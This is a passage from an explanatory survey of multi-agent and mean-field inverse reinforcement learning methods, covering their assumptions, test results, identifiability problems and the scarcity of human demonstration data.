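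Jeon and colleagues also checked how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones. They could not reproduce the correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported, perhaps because their implementation differed. They also found that inferred rewards that correlated weakly with the true ones could still produce expert behaviour. Good scores after retraining are therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the agents want.

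### Using symmetry to stretch the data

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by assuming that the task looks the same after a rotation or reflection. If robots move north to reach a target, they should move east when the whole scene turns 90 degrees clockwise. Four rotations, each with a mirror image, turn one demonstration into eight. The discriminators then learn from the original and transformed data. The method can be added to MA-AIRL or similar algorithms, and the output is again a reward function and a policy for each agent.

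The extra data provably never increase the worst-case bound on the error in the reward, provided that both the environment and the experts' policies are truly symmetric. The proof uses a single reward function for the whole team, so it does not cover agents whose preferences conflict.

The tests used three simulated tasks. In Rendezvous, agents gather without an agreed meeting point. In Pursuit, predators chase prey that moves 1.5 times as fast as they do. In Vicsek, named after a physics model of flocking, agents try to move in the same direction. The table shows the scores of MA-AIRL with symmetry added, using 1,000 demonstrations for Pursuit and 300 for the others. Higher scores are better.

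| Agents | Rendezvous | Pursuit | Vicsek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −28.3 | −79.9 | 270.5 |
| 10 | −23.1 | −70.6 | 286.2 |
| 15 | −29.5 | −60.3 | 268.9 |
| 20 | −26.0 | −61.5 | 255.4 |

Tian and colleagues report that the versions with symmetry beat the originals at every group size, and that the originals got worse as the group grew. Adding symmetry seems to have prevented most of this decline, although the Vicsek score still fell by about 11% between 10 and 20 agents. They also ran the learned policies on groups of five real robots. With symmetry, the robots' cumulative distance was 13% lower in Rendezvous and 17% lower in Pursuit.

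Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for robots on an open floor, but less so for people. For example, a right-handed cook keeps the knife on the right, but a mirrored recording shows the cook using the left hand. An observer who learned from both the original and the mirrored recording would conclude that the cook has no preference between hands.

### Averaging over the other agents

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid training a discriminator against a policy. Their method, MAMQL, is the one that Villin and Dimitrakakis later used as a comparison in their work on altruism. It takes recordings of joint behaviour, labelled by agent, and access to a simulator. For each agent i, it learns the value of an action averaged over what the others do:

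Q̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_others(a_others | s) × Q_i(s, a_i, a_others)

The approach assumes that agent i is noisily rational with respect to Q̄_i. With the other agents' policies held fixed, this is a single-agent problem, so a method such as IQ-Learn can find the Q̄_i that best explains the recordings. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q̄_i gives the agent's average reward for each of its own actions.

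MAMQL then fits a full reward function, which assigns a number to every joint action, so that its averages match these results. Many functions match them, and a penalty term selects one. The method therefore returns a definite number even for joint actions that the recordings contain no information about.

Computing exact averages would also make the computation grow exponentially with the number of agents again, because it requires summing over every combination of actions the other agents might take. With ten agents and five actions each, the other nine have almost two million combinations. MAMQL instead uses the one next state that appears in the recording, which takes little computation but introduces bias.

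The tests used two or four agents. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1 each, or cooperate to collect purple gems worth six times as much. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup. In the third game, four cars cross a junction, gaining 2 for arriving and losing 4 for a collision. The table shows average returns, which are per agent in Gems.

| | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
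|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn extended to several agents | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the demonstrators in Gems and at the junction, but reached only about half their return in Overcooked. It needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the extended IQ-Learn. MA-AIRL's figure is exactly 100,000 in all three games, which suggests the researchers stopped training there.

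The error in MAMQL's inferred rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than that of the other methods. Haynam and colleagues measured this error along the paths agents took during training, so it mostly covers joint actions that occurred and is less informative about how an agent would value situations that never came up.

### Replacing individuals with a population

None of these tests went beyond 20 agents. Mean-field methods can handle populations of any size because they don't represent the other agents individually. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* that these methods reduce all the interactions to one between a representative agent and the population. They represent the population only as a distribution μ, where μ(s) is the share of agents in state s.

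The reward function R(s, a, μ) then takes the agent's own state and action, plus this distribution, instead of a joint action. In the basic version, every agent has the same reward function, the same possible actions and the same odds of moving between states. A *mean-field equilibrium* is a policy π and a distribution μ that satisfy two conditions. The policy must be optimal for an individual who takes μ as given, and μ must be the distribution that results when everyone follows π. For a population that has settled down, this second condition, known as consistency, is

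μ(s′) = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ), summed over states s and actions a

Suppose each computer in a large network is either clean or infected, and a share m are infected. At each step, a clean computer becomes infected with probability m/2, while the owner of an infected one repairs it with probability q. The infected share is consistent if

m = (1 − m) × m/2 + m × (1 − q)

When m is above zero, this simplifies to m = 1 − 2q. If owners repair 30% of the time, 40% of computers stay infected. (A network with no infections is also consistent, because nothing can spread.)

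To infer the owners' reward, an observer first counts the infected computers and then treats the infected share, m = 0.4, as a fixed part of the environment, which reduces the problem to one with a single owner. If owners look only one step ahead and are noisily rational with β = 1, a 0.3 probability of repairing implies that repairing is worth about 0.85 less to them than doing nothing, because ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85.

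The mean-field model has two states and one number, m, whether there are a hundred computers or a million, while a full model of 100 computers would have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 10³⁰. In general, updating the distribution takes about |S|² × |A| multiplications, regardless of the number of agents.

In principle, the observer would have to solve the game for every candidate reward function, because each one leads to its own equilibrium distribution. Chen and colleagues build on earlier adversarial work that avoids this by using the distribution in the demonstrations instead. With enough demonstrations, this still leads to the right reward parameters, because the demonstrators' distribution is consistent with their policy.

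A mean-field model is accurate only if individual chance events average out. If computers were infected roughly independently, with an average of 40% infected, the infected share would typically vary by about 0.05 percentage points among a million computers and about 15 points among ten. The approximation may therefore work for a city's traffic but not for a household.

### What one equilibrium leaves out

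The observer in the computer example has seen only one value of m, 0.4. Owners' reward for repair may rise with infections, as −1.25 + m, or fall with them, as −0.45 − m. Both formulas give −0.85 when m is 0.4. But if a subsidy makes repair worth 0.2 more, infections fall to about 34% under the first and 24% under the second. As with the two hunters, more data from the same equilibrium would not show which is right.

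The same problem arises in Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. Their first test is a malware model with ten levels of severity x. An owner's reward at each step is

−0.1x − 1 × (x × population average) − 0.4 × (1 if the owner repairs)

At equilibrium the population average is always 0.317, so the second feature is 0.317 times the first. Behaviour depends only on their combined weight, −0.1 − 0.317 = −0.417. A reward function with weights of −0.417 and 0 would fit equally well, although it describes owners who don't care how infected other computers are. The researchers compare the recovered policy with the true one, but not the weights.

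### The average-reward method

This method takes the population's distribution and the average value of each feature as input. Alkır and colleagues assume that the observer knows both exactly, along with the probabilities of moving between states. The method finds the most random policy that keeps the distribution unchanged and matches the feature averages. Alkır and colleagues prove that this policy and the observed distribution form a mean-field equilibrium if the true reward belongs to the assumed class.

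One method replaces discounted reward with the average reward per step over the long run. The observer then needs no discount factor, which is useful because a wrong one can lead it to infer the wrong rewards. But the method assumes that people don't care when a reward arrives, as long as the average is the same.

The standard proof that values converge fails without discounting. To repair the proof for their flexible class of reward functions, the researchers require every action to leave some minimum chance of reaching certain states, which makes distant events matter less, much as discounting does. They prove that the search then approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, and that any such point solves the problem.

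The guarantee is stronger when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The problem is then convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and the search converges to the answer at a steady rate if the features and transition probabilities vary enough. The malware example does not meet this condition because one feature is a multiple of another.

The true policy in that example is to repair at severity 0.5 and above. The recovered policy is close, with its largest error, 14 percentage points, at severity 0.5. In the second test, where consumers stay with one of two service providers or switch, the largest error was 6.5 points. This is a modest achievement, since the method had 12 adjustable parameters and the policy consists of only four probabilities. Each consumer's preferred provider was also part of the observed state, so the method did not have to infer it.

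Cao, Li and Wang (2026), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, study populations that cooperate to minimise their total cost. The model has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and one version of their method infers the cost weights from recorded trajectories without needing the equations of motion. They show that different weights can explain the same behaviour, even in this highly structured case, and characterise all the weights that do. They test the method in numerical simulations.

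### Populations with different types

Chen and colleagues relax the assumption that everyone wants the same things. They add a hidden label to each demonstration, such as whether a taxi driver prefers long or short trips. One network infers the label from the whole sequence of states and actions, and another learns a reward function that depends on it. Without a further constraint, the learned reward function could end up unaffected by the label, so the method also favours solutions in which the label is easy to infer from the behaviour.

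In three simulated games about viruses, malware and business investment, the new method stayed close to the experts' policies. Two earlier mean-field methods deviated much more, as expected, because they could not represent different types. The theoretical results for the new method assume that each stage of training reaches its optimum.

The method allows for different types of agent but not for interaction between them. Each label defines a separate mean-field game with its own distribution, and agents respond only to the distribution of their own type. This keeps the mathematics of the basic model intact, but it leaves out, for example, the competition for passengers between drivers who like long trips and drivers who like short ones when both work in the same streets.

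### Where the demonstrations came from

The tests used almost no human behaviour.

| Method | Agents | Source of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention version of MA-AIRL | 2–16 | Programs trained on the true rewards |
| Symmetry-guided IRL | 5–20 | Trained programs, and a fixed flocking rule in Vicsek |
| MAMQL | 2–4 | Trained programs |
| Mean-field IRL with hidden types | Large population | Calculated equilibria, plus New York taxi records |
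| Mean-field IRL with average reward | Large population | Calculated equilibria |

Researchers know the true rewards of artificial experts, so they can check the inferred rewards against them. But most of these experts were built to maximise reward, as the methods assume. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases their noisily rational model can't capture. Some artificial experts didn't fit the assumptions either. Jeon and colleagues' experts always took their most likely action, which removes the occasional mistakes that show how strong a preference is. The agents in the Vicsek model follow a rule for aligning with their neighbours, so they have no preferences to recover.

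The taxi test comes closest to studying real people. Chen and colleagues took a month of trip records from part of Queens, divided the area into a 10 × 10 grid and assumed two types of driver. They report that policies based on the rewards they inferred would raise drivers' average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, or about 11 to 16 cents a ride, compared with an earlier model of the same data. Drivers would serve 0.4% to 0.7% fewer passengers, and most of the lost trips would be short.

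These figures do not show that the method found what drivers want. The records mainly supplied the demand for rides, and nobody compared the two inferred types with real drivers' preferences. The researchers also calculated the profits with the function that their method inferred. A policy optimised for that function should beat one optimised for a different function, whether or not the inferred function describes real drivers.

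We therefore have reasonable evidence that these methods can reproduce the behaviour of artificial agents in groups of up to 20, or in much larger populations of identical agents, but hardly any evidence yet that they can recover human preferences at either scale.

### People are not interchangeable

Suppose half of a town's residents always cycle to work and half always drive. A model with one reward function for everybody would represent the typical resident as indifferent between the two. It would then predict that nobody would mind much if the cycle lanes closed, although half the town would be badly affected. Following individuals over time would reveal these two groups, since the same people cycle every day. A method with hidden types could use this information, but someone has to choose the number of types in advance.

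A population distribution also leaves out relationships. People often care more about particular others, such as a partner or a colleague, than about the average person. A mean-field model represents a parent driving their child to school in the same way as any other driver.

Groups that mix people with AI agents fit the model even worse. Copies of one assistant tend to make the same choice at the same time, so their behaviour doesn't average out as independent choices do. If 300,000 agents in a population of a million are copies of one assistant, a single update could change the behaviour of 30% of the population at once.

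A better starting point might be a model with one distribution for people and another for AI agents, in which both kinds of agent respond to both distributions. Mean-field models with several types exist, but Chen and colleagues object that they require knowing each agent's type beforehand. That requirement is a serious problem for modelling taxi drivers with private tastes, but less of one here. A system's designers usually know which agents are machines and what policy they follow, so only the people's rewards would be unknown.

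Mean-field IRL also assumes that the population has settled into equilibrium, and co-training disrupts that equilibrium whenever the AI system changes. But once people have adapted to a change, the observer has a second equilibrium to learn from. In the computer example, the observer could use a second infection rate to tell whether repair becomes more or less attractive as infections spread, provided the owners still want the same things.
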